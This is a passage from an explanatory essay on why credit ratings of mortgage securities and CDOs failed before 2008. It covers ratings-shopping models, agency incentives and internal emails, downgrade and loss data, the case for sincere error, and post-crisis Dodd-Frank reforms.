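3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85 notch

The rating is nearly a full notch too high on average, even though nobody has lied. With two agencies to choose from, it is 0.56 notch too high.

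The bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so a standard deviation of two notches makes it 1.7 notches. It shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. With a standard deviation of one notch and a correlation of c between the agencies' errors, the bias is 0.85 × √(1 − c), or 0.42 notch when c is 0.75. Shopping creates bias only when the agencies' ratings differ, so it can't account for an error that all of them shared, such as expecting house prices to keep rising.

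In the mortgage market, banks shopped mostly over subordination, since they already knew they wanted an AAA rating on the top tranche. If three agencies require 18%, 20% and 22% subordination for AAA, a bank that needs only one rating hires the most lenient agency and sells 82% of the pool as AAA bonds. If buyers insist on two ratings, the bank must also meet the 20% requirement, which is the middle estimate and is unbiased if the agencies' errors are symmetrical. Most of the tranches that He and colleagues studied had more than one rating, so 0.85 probably overestimates the bias in this market for honest agencies with errors of about one notch.

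But the agency that wants 22% gets no business in either case, and its managers will notice. In October 2007 Moody's chief credit officer wrote in an internal memo that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers gave the work to whichever agency required the least protection for the top grade. He concluded that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Shopping can therefore lead agencies to loosen their standards, even if they start out honest.

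In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed an explanation for why ratings shopping became a serious problem only after decades of issuer-pays. In their model, the agencies report honestly, and investors don't correct for the ratings they never see. The agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so the seller publishes every rating because each additional one makes buyers more confident. When an asset is complex, the ratings differ more, and the seller benefits from hiding the low ones. Greater complexity can therefore create the bias even if no one becomes greedier, and mortgage securities were harder to assess than most corporate bonds.

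The model depends on how naive investors are. A buyer who knew that a bank had consulted three agencies and published the best opinion could simply subtract 0.85 notch. Some buyers seem to have made a correction of this kind. He and colleagues compared yields, meaning the annual return that a buyer gets at the purchase price, on tranches rated below AAA. Those with one rating yielded about 9% more than those with three, and those with two yielded about 4% more. (These are percentages of the yield, not percentage points.)

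### When a good name is not enough

The agencies' usual answer to all this was that they couldn't afford to lie, because a rating from a discredited agency is worthless. Bolton and colleagues worked out when that is true. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency's private analysis is correct with probability e. It earns the fee f only for a good rating, because an issuer won't pay to publish a bad one. If it gives a good rating against its own analysis and the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth R. An agency whose analysis has come out badly will inflate the rating if

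f > e × p × R

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for lying: the chance that the investment is bad (e), times the chance that a bad investment defaults (p), times the cost of exposure (R). If e is 80%, p is 10% and R is $10 million, the expected penalty is $800,000, so a $1 million fee makes lying profitable. If p is 20%, the expected penalty is $1.6 million, and the agency tells the truth for the same fee. Reputation therefore deters lying least in a boom, when even bad loans rarely default because borrowers can refinance.

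The size of the fee depends on how many investors are trusting, by which the model means that they take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors know that an agency with these incentives would call anything good, so they ignore the rating. In the version with one agency, the most it can charge for an inflated rating is

f = 2αV_G − V_0

where α is the share of investors who are trusting, V_G is the price they will pay per unit for an investment with a good rating (each then buys two units), and V_0 is the price at which the issuer could have sold one unit to everybody without a rating. The more trusting investors there are, the more a false rating is worth. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers might be trusting, since their pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, and that hedge funds might be sophisticated.

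In this model, adding a second agency often makes the market less efficient, even though investors could compare two opinions, because the issuer can hide whichever one it dislikes. This is a reason to doubt that more competition would have fixed the ratings. The finding that slicing a pool into tranches serves only to deceive trusting investors is less convincing. Everyone in the model is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average returns. Safe debt has no special value to such people, so the model excludes the main honest reason for slicing.

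The model overstates the expected penalty for lying because it assumes that after a default investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied. The authors call this assumption "somewhat extreme". In 2008 the agencies blamed a historic fall in house prices, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that, carelessness or dishonesty explained the failed ratings. If investors catch only half the lies, the expected penalty is half as large.

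Bolton and colleagues mostly take R as given. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let a single agency build up its reputation over time and decide when to use it up. They found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough fraction of its income comes from something other than complex products. Once complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough. An investor who trusted such an agency more because of its long record would therefore rely on it most when it was most likely to inflate ratings. The theory is too abstract to show whether 44% of revenue is too high, but it implies that reputation disciplined Moody's less at the peak than when it mainly rated companies.

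A later case suggests that an agency may respond to a damaged reputation by becoming more lenient. S&P made a procedural mistake that shut it out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial property loans. Issuers chose which agencies to hire, and they were not looking for strictness. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and that issuers began hiring it again for some of their deals.

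### Emails and testimony

In 2010 Levin's Senate subcommittee and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned current and former employees of the agencies. The subcommittee also obtained hundreds of thousands of internal documents from Moody's and S&P. Its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, listed the drive for market share, pressure from banks, poor models and too few staff among the causes of the inaccurate ratings.

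The most damaging documents concern market share. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of the ratings model could have come out months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers" so that S&P would keep its share of the market. (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, and many have little proof of income.) This is much stronger evidence than a general complaint about greed because it ties a commercial motive to particular numbers in the model.

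S&P also avoided applying better models to securities it had already rated. In July 2006 it changed its mortgage model to require 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities, but did not retest the old ones. It had also revised its CDO model in the summer of 2005 but held the new version back for more than a year. Levin concluded from the emails that S&P delayed because it expected the new model to force downgrades, disrupt the CDO market and hurt its profits. Moody's didn't retest its existing mortgage securities either. A buyer in late 2006 could therefore have found two BBB bonds, the newer of which had to meet a much stricter standard.

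Agencies sometimes rated deals that their own analysts doubted. The Swiss bank UBS asked for ratings on a CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, and then failed to cooperate with the analysts. An S&P analyst asked colleagues why they had to put up with this and added, "Deals likely not to perform." S&P and Moody's still gave AAA ratings to the top four tranches in April 2007, then downgraded the CDO six months later. That April, another analyst wrote in an internal message, quoted by Bolton and colleagues, that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

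Other emails suggest routine more than pressure. In January 2007 an S&P analyst working on a Goldman Sachs deal asked whether loans from the subprime lender Fremont needed special treatment, because they had been performing badly. A senior colleague replied that S&P didn't treat Fremont's loans any differently. Another asked whether the borrowers' credit scores were current and, when told they were, wrote "You are good to go". Three weeks earlier, S&P analysts had shared an article about Fremont cutting off 8,000 brokers whose loans had some of the industry's highest delinquency rates. No banker had to pressure the analysts, because S&P's procedure didn't account for what they knew about Fremont. All five of the deal's AAA tranches later fell to junk.

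Mark Froeba, a lawyer who had worked in Moody's CDO group for ten years, blamed the firm's managers. Froeba (2010), in *Testimony of Mark Froeba*, told the Commission that they had "deliberately engineered a change to its culture" so that analysis would never endanger market share or revenue. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's parent company, blamed competitors when he spoke to employees in 2007. He said that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005, when "everything was investment grade". Both men were describing the effect of competition on standards, since a manager who believes that competitors have become reckless can either follow them or lose business. A managing director at Moody's wrote that the firm's errors made it look incompetent, or as though "we sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a little of both.

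The agencies had a serious defense, and the best-known exchange about fees is less clear than it first appeared. A banker at Merrill Lynch accepted Moody's revised charges for a deal on the assumption that Moody's would work toward "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". In a longer version of the correspondence, which reached Levin the day before the hearing, Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees. The banker plainly tried to link fees to ratings, but the emails don't establish that Moody's agreed.

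The agencies also argued that they had become stricter as the loans got worse. Michael Kanef, who ran structured finance at Moody's, told the Senate in 2007 that Moody's had raised its loss expectations and the protection it required for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, and had repeatedly warned the market about weaker lending and inflated house prices. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, said in testimony quoted by Ashcraft and colleagues that "virtually every other market participant and observer" had also failed to expect what happened. Weill (2010) said in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that Moody's still believed in early 2007 that the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection.

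Many people at the agencies probably believed this. But an increase of 30% was small compared with the errors. Moody's eventually tripled its loss estimate for the pool Lowenstein followed. Sharma's point is also a better defense of the forecasts than of the decision to leave old ratings unchanged after S&P had built a stricter model. We can't tell from the emails how common such decisions were, because investigators chose them from a huge collection. Statistical tests are better suited to finding broad patterns, and Ashcraft and colleagues found that standards declined between early 2005 and mid-2007.

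### Buyers who needed the grade

Issuers worked harder for AAA ratings because buyers were not free to ignore them. In 1975 the SEC changed its rules on the capital that brokers must keep to absorb losses, letting them hold less against bonds with good ratings. The SEC then had to decide whose ratings counted, so it created a category called the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) and put the three main agencies in it.

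Congress and other regulators then used the same category in their own rules. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists banks, brokers, insurers, pension funds and money market funds among the institutions that faced restrictions based on investment grade. Some pension funds could not buy anything below it. Few competitors could enter the market, because investors who needed an official rating had no use for an unofficial one. White called the system an "absolute barrier to entry". Seven firms once held the status, but mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no others until 2003.

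A high rating also saved banks money. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AAA or AA. A bank that sold $1 billion of home loans and bought $1 billion of AAA mortgage securities could reduce its required capital from $40 million to $16 million, although it was still exposed to the housing market. The rating was valuable to this bank even if its own analysts thought the rating was too generous.

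Some banks avoided the capital requirement on long-term securities by setting up separate companies, called conduits, which bought the securities with money borrowed for a few weeks or months. In July 2004 regulators exempted banks from an accounting rule that would have put these companies back on the banks' books. The short-term debt funding such arrangements grew from about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007. The banks usually guaranteed the conduits' funding, so they kept most of the risk, as He and colleagues explain.

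In a 1999 article, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, Frank Partnoy, a law professor and former derivatives salesman, argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licenses" more than information. A favorable rating gave the issuer access to buyers who otherwise could not hold the bond or would have needed more capital to do so. Partnoy thought this explained why the agencies had become much more profitable since the 1970s, even though rating changes often came after bond prices had moved. Slow or inaccurate agencies should lose customers if they sell only information, but a license keeps its value as long as the regulator accepts it, however poor the analysis.

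He and colleagues cite evidence against an extreme version of this argument. Corporate ratings contain information that isn't already in bond prices. Moody's had also sold ratings to willing subscribers for decades before the SEC created the NRSRO designation. But Partnoy's claim is about proportions, and it seems strongest for the mortgage securities of the 2000s, where issuers needed the AAA label to raise nearly all of their money.

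His argument also fills a gap in the model of Bolton and colleagues, where the threat to an agency is that investors will ignore it after it lies. An insurer that must use an NRSRO rating can't ignore all three agencies, however little it trusts them. That makes R smaller and inflating ratings more attractive. The courts added little to the threat. When the hedge fund Pursuit Partners sued over the Vertical CDO, Moody's and S&P dropped out of the case because the law then barred private suits against them, even for reckless ratings.

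Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, doubt that issuer-pays was the main problem. In their model, concern for reputation keeps ratings sound even though the issuer pays and can hide a rating it dislikes. They put more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. Sharma made a related complaint to a House committee in 2008, saying that people had used ratings "in ways for which they were not designed", as *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* reported. He had a point, since the agencies did not write the capital rules. But the rules alone can't explain why S&P analysts were massaging numbers to keep business from going to Moody's and Fitch. The legal demand for AAA ratings made the market large and the buyers undemanding, and competition for fees led agencies to lower their standards to win business.

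### What AAA yields reveal about buyers

A buyer who doubted a bond could demand a higher yield. If buyers studied the mortgages themselves, bonds that later went bad should have had higher yields from the start than other bonds with the same rating.

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, tested this on RMBS in work first circulated in 2009. He found that initial yields predicted later downgrades and defaults even after he controlled for ratings, so buyers as a group knew something the ratings left out. But this did not hold for AAA tranches, which made up most of the market. Buyers of the riskier tranches had evidently looked at the pools or hired someone who had, while buyers of AAA tranches either hadn't looked or hadn't learned anything useful.

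Investors weren't completely indifferent, however. A study by He and colleagues found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, buyers demanded yield spreads about 10% higher on tranches from large issuers than on similar tranches from small ones. (A yield spread is the extra yield over a safer benchmark.) The effect was about the same for AAA tranches as for the rest, and it was absent in other years. The researchers interpret this as a sign that investors suspected the agencies of favoring their biggest customers. This fits with Adelino's result if AAA buyers paid attention to the seller's name, which was easy to check, but not to the loans, which took much more work to examine.

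The evidence is mixed on whether investors earned higher yields on complex deals. A study by He and colleagues found higher yields on AAA tranches from deals with more tranches. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) used a different measure of complexity and found no extra yield, even though a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with 17% more defaults among AAA securities. Buyers may have noticed an obvious feature such as the number of tranches without understanding which deals were riskier.

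Even the suspicious buyers asked for little extra yield on large issuers' tranches, an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year across all grades. At that rate, making up for a 10% loss would take more than 60 years. A higher yield also doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer was being careful. The capital rules treated all AAA mortgage securities alike, so a bank that wanted to earn as much as possible on a given amount of capital had a reason to pick those with the highest yields, which were often the ones other investors trusted least.

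## How badly the ratings failed and which explanation fits

Investors who bought AAA mortgage securities for a small extra yield could afford only tiny losses. How badly they did depends on which securities they held and on whether "failure" means a downgrade (a lowered opinion) or a realised loss (money the holder never gets back).

### Downgrades

By early 2008, Moody's had downgraded 53.7% of the subprime tranches it rated in 2006. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz used Moody's records to count downgrades of all kinds of structured securities, including those backed by car loans and office buildings.

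| Year | Tranches with a rating on 1 January | Downgrades during the year | Average size of a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 71,462 | 986 | 2.5 notches |
| 2007 | 94,127 | 8,109 | 4.7 notches |
| 2008, to September | 112,908 | 36,880 | 5.8 notches |

Moody's sometimes downgraded the same tranche more than once in a year, so the third column counts downgrades, not tranches. Nearly two-thirds of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans, a market label that covered most subprime lending. Commercial property accounted for about 1%. Moody's downgraded AAA tranches 11,327 times in the first nine months of 2008.

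Downgrades of company bonds had been smaller, even in bad years. In the recession at the start of the decade, Moody's downgraded more than 30% of them, but by an average of only 1.8 notches. (A cut of six notches takes a bond from AAA to A−.) Benmelech and Dlugosz infer that the structured ratings were inflated from the start. Those ratings were too high, but the size of the cuts doesn't show that anyone inflated them on purpose, because thin tranches turn a modest forecasting error into a large downgrade, as a simulation by Coval and colleagues showed.

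The agencies had seen a smaller wave of downgrades only a few years before they rated the mortgage CDOs. In 2002 and 2003 Moody's downgraded an average of 4.6% of structured tranches a year. CDOs of junk-rated company bonds did especially badly, because a recession had damaged the whole class.

CDOs backed mostly by mortgage securities fared worst. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed 916 CDOs of all types and found that only 36.9% of their AAA ratings were intact by July 2009. Among CDOs of asset-backed securities, which were mostly mortgage securities, 78.6% of the AAA tranches had lost the grade, compared with 30% among CDOs of company loans.

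### Realised losses

Far more AAA mortgage securities lost their rating than lost much money. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) traced the payments on American residential mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008, excluding those guaranteed by a government-backed agency. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones had lost less than the rest.

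In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) identified 727 CDOs of asset-backed securities issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion. They put the losses at $420 billion, or 65%. About 71% of those losses had occurred by March 2011, and they estimated the rest from the value of the remaining collateral. The senior AAA tranches lost an average of 55%. The junior AAA tranches lost an average of 80%, and at least half of them lost everything.

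A rough check suggests that a few small deals do not explain these averages. By the same researchers' figures, AAA tranches made up about $536 billion of the total. Even if every tranche below AAA became worthless, those tranches would account for only $105 billion of the losses. The AAA tranches must therefore have lost at least the other $315 billion, or 59% of their original value.

Both results can be true because the CDOs depended on thin tranches low in the mortgage pools. According to Cordell and colleagues, losses of 8% on subprime loans were enough to wipe out the BBB bonds that went into the riskier CDOs, whereas AAA bonds backed directly by the loans had average subordination of 23%. If every pool loses 15%, the AAA mortgage bond pays in full and a AAA bond from a CDO of BBB tranches pays nothing. (AAA bonds backed by better mortgages had only about 6% subordination, which probably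 explains why they did worse than the subprime ones.)

An agency that downgrades the mortgage bond in this example has not made a mistake. If it first expected the pool to lose 5%, the 23% cushion was more than four times the expected loss. Once it expects the pool to lose 15%, the cushion is only about one and a half times that loss, which is too little for AAA, although the bond may well pay in full. The downgrade can still hurt investors who must follow rules on ratings, because they may have to sell the bond when no one is buying.

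"AAA failed" is therefore true of nearly all these securities if it refers to the grade, but mainly of the CDOs if it refers to large losses. The RMBS still had an average loss of 2.3%, nearly fifty times the 0.05% that Levin gave as the historical expected loss on AAA investments. An explanation of the failure has to account for a moderate error in rating RMBS and an enormous one in rating CDOs.

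### Evidence of distorted incentives

One of the three agencies supplied Griffin and Tang with data most researchers lack, the output of its own model. For each of the 916 CDOs, the data showed what share of the deal could be rated AAA under the agency's model. The actual AAA share was larger in 84% of the deals, and by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

The agency added the most AAA to the CDOs with the weakest model results. In the bottom fifth of deals by model result, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency gave AAA to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the model supported 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. Deals with very different collateral therefore had AAA tranches of fairly similar size, as one would expect if the banks had a size in mind.

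A rating committee is supposed to consider things that a model leaves out, such as insurance on the bonds or an experienced manager, but Griffin and Tang found that these didn't explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also had more downgrades later, a result that remains in the published version (Griffin and Tang 2012). If the committees had been correcting the model's mistakes, these CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

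The agency also had a published limit on how often a AAA tranche might default, but only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs it rated before April 2007 met that limit. Most met only the limit for AA. From about April 2007, most new CDOs complied exactly. The effect on the size of the AAA tranche was small, about 2.7 percentage points, but the abrupt change makes it hard to believe that nobody at the agency had noticed the earlier breaches.

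Still, the additions cannot have caused most of the losses on mortgage CDOs. Cordell and colleagues found that the average CDO lost 65% of its value. At that loss, holders of the AAA bonds lose 53% of their money if 75% of the CDO is AAA, and 44% if only 63% is, which was roughly the average share that the agency's model allowed. (Both AAA shares come from a sample that includes CDOs of company loans.) Following the model would have reduced investors' losses, but the AAA rating would still have been wrong.

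The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 30,499 tranches held by 534 CDOs and found a pattern that shopping would produce. They controlled for the type of security and the date of issue, and found that tranches rated by only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 than those rated by three. For tranches that started as AAA, the gap between one rating and two was 13.8 points.

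But only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, so their extra risk of 6.1 percentage points adds about 0.4 points to the overall downgrade rate of 17.65%. Without the controls, tranches with more ratings had more downgrades.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports the opposite result for CDOs themselves. AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors had paid a premium for the second rating. Each agency also raised its ratings beyond what its model supported when the other's assumptions were more lenient. The two studies conflict if they are read as tests of whether a second rating protects the buyer, but they measured different things. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked mostly at the securities that went into CDOs, and at downgrades early in the crisis, while the other study looked at defaults on the CDOs.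 A few sellers of mortgage bonds may well have shopped for a single generous rating while Moody's and S&P matched each other's leniency on CDOs. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between the main combinations of agencies, which fits the idea that the two agencies matched each other on CDOs.

"Are All Ratings Created Equal?" (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compares mortgage securities that large and small issuers sold between 2004 and 2006. Buyers demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities, which later fell further in price than similar securities from small issuers. The extra yield was therefore justified, though far too small. The agencies seem to have rated large issuers, their best customers, more generously, although those issuers may also have had worse loans in ways the researchers couldn't see.

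Ashcraft and colleagues found that the ratings on subprime and Alt-A deals did contain information about risk, because riskier pools received smaller AAA tranches. Yet among deals with the same ratings, those with visibly riskier loans or more undocumented incomes did worse throughout 2001 to 2007, not only at the peak. The agencies had the facts and gave them too little weight. They could have done this to please their clients or because their models were mediocre, and the long duration of the pattern slightly favours the second explanation.

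### Evidence of sincere error

If the people who built these securities knew that a crash was coming, they should have protected their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They used public records to compare the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitisation managers with those of lawyers and of stock analysts who did not cover housing. The managers did not sell before the crash or hold back from buying. Some groups of managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, and their homes were worse investments than those of the comparison groups.

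This is good evidence of what those people believed, because a house is a large purchase and people don't buy one to mislead others about their beliefs. It is weaker evidence about the ratings. The sample came mainly from firms that issued or invested in the securities, and a manager who knows that the loans in a deal are bad may still buy a second home because prices are rising.

The banks' own losses also suggest that dealers were not knowingly selling bad CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the big CDO arrangers and insurers had believed their own models and kept the tranches they considered safest. Cordell and colleagues compared the performance of the 17 largest dealers' CDOs with what the deals' characteristics would predict. The four worst dealers by this measure were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, all of which lost heavily on CDOs themselves.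 Citigroup alone wrote off $34.1 billion. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, ranked seventh and eleventh worst. If dealers had been knowingly selling bad deals, those two should have ranked among the worst.

People within a bank can have different interests and information. The managers who bought the tranches earned bonuses on them, and senior executives at several banks later told investigators that they hadn't known how much subprime risk the firm was carrying. A bank's losses suggest that the bank was fooled, but the rating agencies, which did not own the bonds, could have been fooled too or could have helped to fool it.

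Foote, Gerardi and Willen made the broadest case for sincere error in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, published in 2012. They argued that lenders, investors and borrowers mostly acted sensibly given a shared belief that house prices would not fall much. One of their exhibits is a set of forecasts that Lehman Brothers made in 2005 for subprime loans:

| House prices | Probability, according to Lehman | Loss on the loans |
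|---|---|---|
| Rise by 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise by 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise by 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5% a year for three years, then rise by 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts understood that subprime loans would perform terribly if house prices fell, but they underestimated how likely a fall was. This evidence suggests that the other errors followed from one mistaken forecast about house prices.

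That explanation fits the AAA mortgage bonds rather well. Even in Lehman's worst case, the loss of 17.1% is less than the bonds' average subordination of 23%. Someone who honestly believed the table could call those bonds very safe, while acknowledging that a worse fall was possible.

Believing that house prices would probably keep rising was not enough to justify the CDO ratings. Lehman gave a 5% chance to a scenario with a loss of 17.1%, more than twice what it took to wipe out the BBB mortgage bonds. That would also have wiped out the AAA tranche of a CDO made up of BBB subprime bonds. Fitch's limit for a AAA CDO tranche, which Griffin and Tang cite, was a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, so even on Lehman's optimistic figures the tranche was about sixty times too risky for its grade. The scenario with flat prices might have destroyed it as well, depending on how much of the loss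 the pools' spare interest could cover. Someone who held this housing forecast could accept the ratings only by not working out what the forecast implied for the CDOs.

### Two groups of specialists

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained how people could avoid doing so without intending to deceive. His 2011 paper, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, drew on documents and 87 interviews, most of them oral histories. RMBS and CDOs are built in much the same way, but separate groups of specialists worked on them, with different methods and, in the rating agencies, in different departments. When banks began making CDOs out of mortgage securities, the CDO specialists took the mortgage specialists' grades as given, as happened at Moody's, and used tools developed for company debt.

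Each group could do its job competently by its own standards, but neither asked what would happen to the finished CDO if house prices fell nationwide. The arrangement also made it profitable for banks to buy up BBB mortgage bonds for CDOs. MacKenzie argues that this trade pushed out the investors who used to buy the lower tranches of RMBS and had watched loan quality because their own money was next in line for losses.

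Cordell and colleagues found that from 2002 until late 2006, about 90% of BBB subprime bonds by value went into CDOs. Banks also reused the same bonds through credit default swaps, which let a CDO take on the risk of a bond without owning it. In all, 5,496 BBB bonds appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, and $64 billion of bonds became $140 billion of collateral. An agency that rated one deal at a time had little chance to notice that hundreds of CDOs depended on the same bonds. A firm called Intex sold the data needed to trace the overlap, but no one was responsible for tracing it.

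MacKenzie's account is more compatible with the incentive studies than it may seem. Having separate departments explains how the gap between the two kinds of rating arose, but not why it lasted for years while banks were making money from it, or why one agency added to the AAA share mostly where its model allowed the smallest share.

### Could anyone have met the standard?

All of these explanations assume that a better or more honest agency could have rated the CDOs correctly. Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, disputes that. The argument starts from the same rule of probability that sets the value of any credential. If τ (tau) is the reliability that a grade promises and π is the share of candidates that are sound, then sound candidates must be more likely than unsound ones to receive the grade by a factor of at least

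required ratio = τ / (1 − τ) × (1 − π) / π

If half the candidates in the pool are sound, the ratio must be 9,999 for a reliability of 99.99% and 999 for 99.9%, which is closer to the record of AAA company bonds.

The available information limits how high the ratio can be. Each file of facts that an analyst might have about a security has its own ratio, which is how often sound securities produce that file divided by how often unsound ones do. A rating rule approves a set of files, and its ratio is an average over that set, so it can't be higher than the ratio for the most favourable file. If that maximum is below the required ratio, no rule can deliver the promised reliability, however clever or honest the agency is. Processing the same facts in a new way can't raise the maximum either.

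The theorem is correct. It requires that no possible file rule out failure, which is reasonable for a mortgage security, and that the file contain everything the agency knows, including the committee's private judgment. Its implications for 2006 depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Pollanen assumes that at most half the candidates were sound and that the maximum ratio was 100, about a hundredth of what 99.99% reliability requires.

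The figure of one half is based on how many AAA securities later lost the grade. In the calculation, a security fails if an agency downgrades it to junk within five years, whether or not its holder loses money. That makes little difference for the CDOs, which mostly did lose money, but some of the supporting evidence comes from RMBS, which mostly didn't. A more serious problem is that the CDOs failed together. The share of sound candidates was close to 100% if house prices kept rising and close to zero if they crashed. With a share of 99%, the required ratio for 99.99% reliability drops to about 101. The agencies most needed a better estimate of the chance of a housing crash, and a finer way of sorting CDOs would have helped them much less.

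The maximum of 100 comes from the accuracy of published credit models. A good model scores a sound borrower above an unsound one about 90% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves and the lender sets the passing score so high that only 1 in 1,000 unsound borrowers passes, sound borrowers pass at 101 times the rate of unsound ones. If only 1 in 10,000 passes, the ratio is 283, and it grows without limit as the passing score rises. Pollanen's own benchmark therefore has no maximum, and the basic theorem rules nothing out.

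Much of the argument still holds when many candidates must be approved. If the lender sets the bar so that only 1 in 1,000 unsound candidates pass, it also turns away about 90% of the sound ones. No agency could have stayed in the mortgage business while rejecting that many. If the lender lowers the bar until 90% of the sound candidates pass, about 30% of the unsound ones pass too, so sound candidates are only 3 times as likely to pass. Pollanen proves a second version of the theorem for agencies that must approve some minimum share of candidates, and this is the one that fits the years before 2008. Agencies could perhaps have found a few CDOs that deserved AAA, but it is much less plausible that they could have found hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

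But an agency can also demand more subordination instead of just approving or rejecting a tranche. Pollanen acknowledges that this changes the problem and can make the standard attainable without new information. For example, the information behind the AAA subprime mortgage bonds was at least as poor as Pollanen describes, but most of them paid nearly everything they owed because they had a lot of subordination. The impossibility result therefore applies to CDOs with the subordination they actually had. Much more subordination would have left fewer AAA bonds to sell, and for CDOs of BBB tranches perhaps so few that the deals made no profit.

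An agency that admits it can't estimate an extreme loss should ask for a larger margin of safety, but the agencies had commercial reasons to ask for a smaller one. Sincere optimism about house prices can explain most of what went wrong with the AAA mortgage bonds. For the CDOs, the split between departments and the pressure to approve deals also contributed, and the studies don't allow a reliable estimate of how much each factor mattered. Optimism and commercial interest may not have been separate motives, since an analyst whose employer profits from an optimistic assumption has little reason to test it and can go on believing it in good faith.

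## Rating reform since 2008 and the rating of AI borrowers

After the 2008 crash, American lawmakers tried to make buyers less dependent on ratings and to make careless ratings more expensive for the agencies. This partly worked for banks. But insurers still need ratings, issuers still pay for most of them, and the agencies now have to rate companies borrowing huge sums to build AI.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

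The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ordered federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Under the old rules, banks needed much less capital to hold AAA mortgage securities than to hold the underlying loans. Regulators replaced the ratings with a formula based on a tranche's subordination, the capital the underlying loans would require, and the share of those loans already in trouble. A generous rating no longer reduces the capital an American bank must hold against these securities.

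The order did not bind the states, which regulate insurance in the US. In 2009, state regulators stopped relying on ratings for home-mortgage securities and hired the investment firm Pimco to estimate losses instead, but they kept using ratings for most other bonds.

Dodd-Frank also gave the SEC an office that examines every official agency each year. Agencies must publish figures on how their past ratings performed and keep sales staff out of rating decisions. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose debt they rated, the agency must review those ratings. Under a separate SEC rule, a bank that sells a structured security must share its data with agencies it didn't hire, so that they can publish their own opinions. Agencies have little reason to do so, because nobody pays them for these opinions.

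Investors who sue an agency now have to show less at the start of the case. They need facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security. A second change made agencies liable as experts for ratings printed in offering documents, but it failed almost immediately because the agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so issuers could not sell new securities of this kind to the public. The day after the president signed the law, the SEC announced that it would not enforce the requirement.

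In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing their own rating agency. A board made up mostly of investors would instead have assigned an agency to rate each new security. This would have ended ratings shopping, but not the errors that all the agencies shared.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with an order for the SEC to study it. SEC staff set out several options in December 2012 without choosing one, and the SEC let the matter drop after a public discussion in 2013. Opponents had argued that agencies have less reason to do good work if they are guaranteed assignments, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because before 2008 agencies competing for issuers' business could lose work by being strict.

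The Justice Department and the states also pursued the agencies over their old ratings. In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P acknowledged that concern for its business with issuers had influenced when it tested and introduced new CDO models. Levin had concluded much the same from the firm's emails. In January 2017 Moody's paid almost $864 million in a similar settlement and acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published. Neither firm admitted to breaking the law.

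The two payments totaled about $2.2 billion, a little over a third of the three agencies' 2007 revenue, and came eight to ten years after the worst ratings. A manager deciding in 2006 whether to upset a large client would have had to care a great deal about the distant future for such penalties to matter.

### Private ratings at insurance companies

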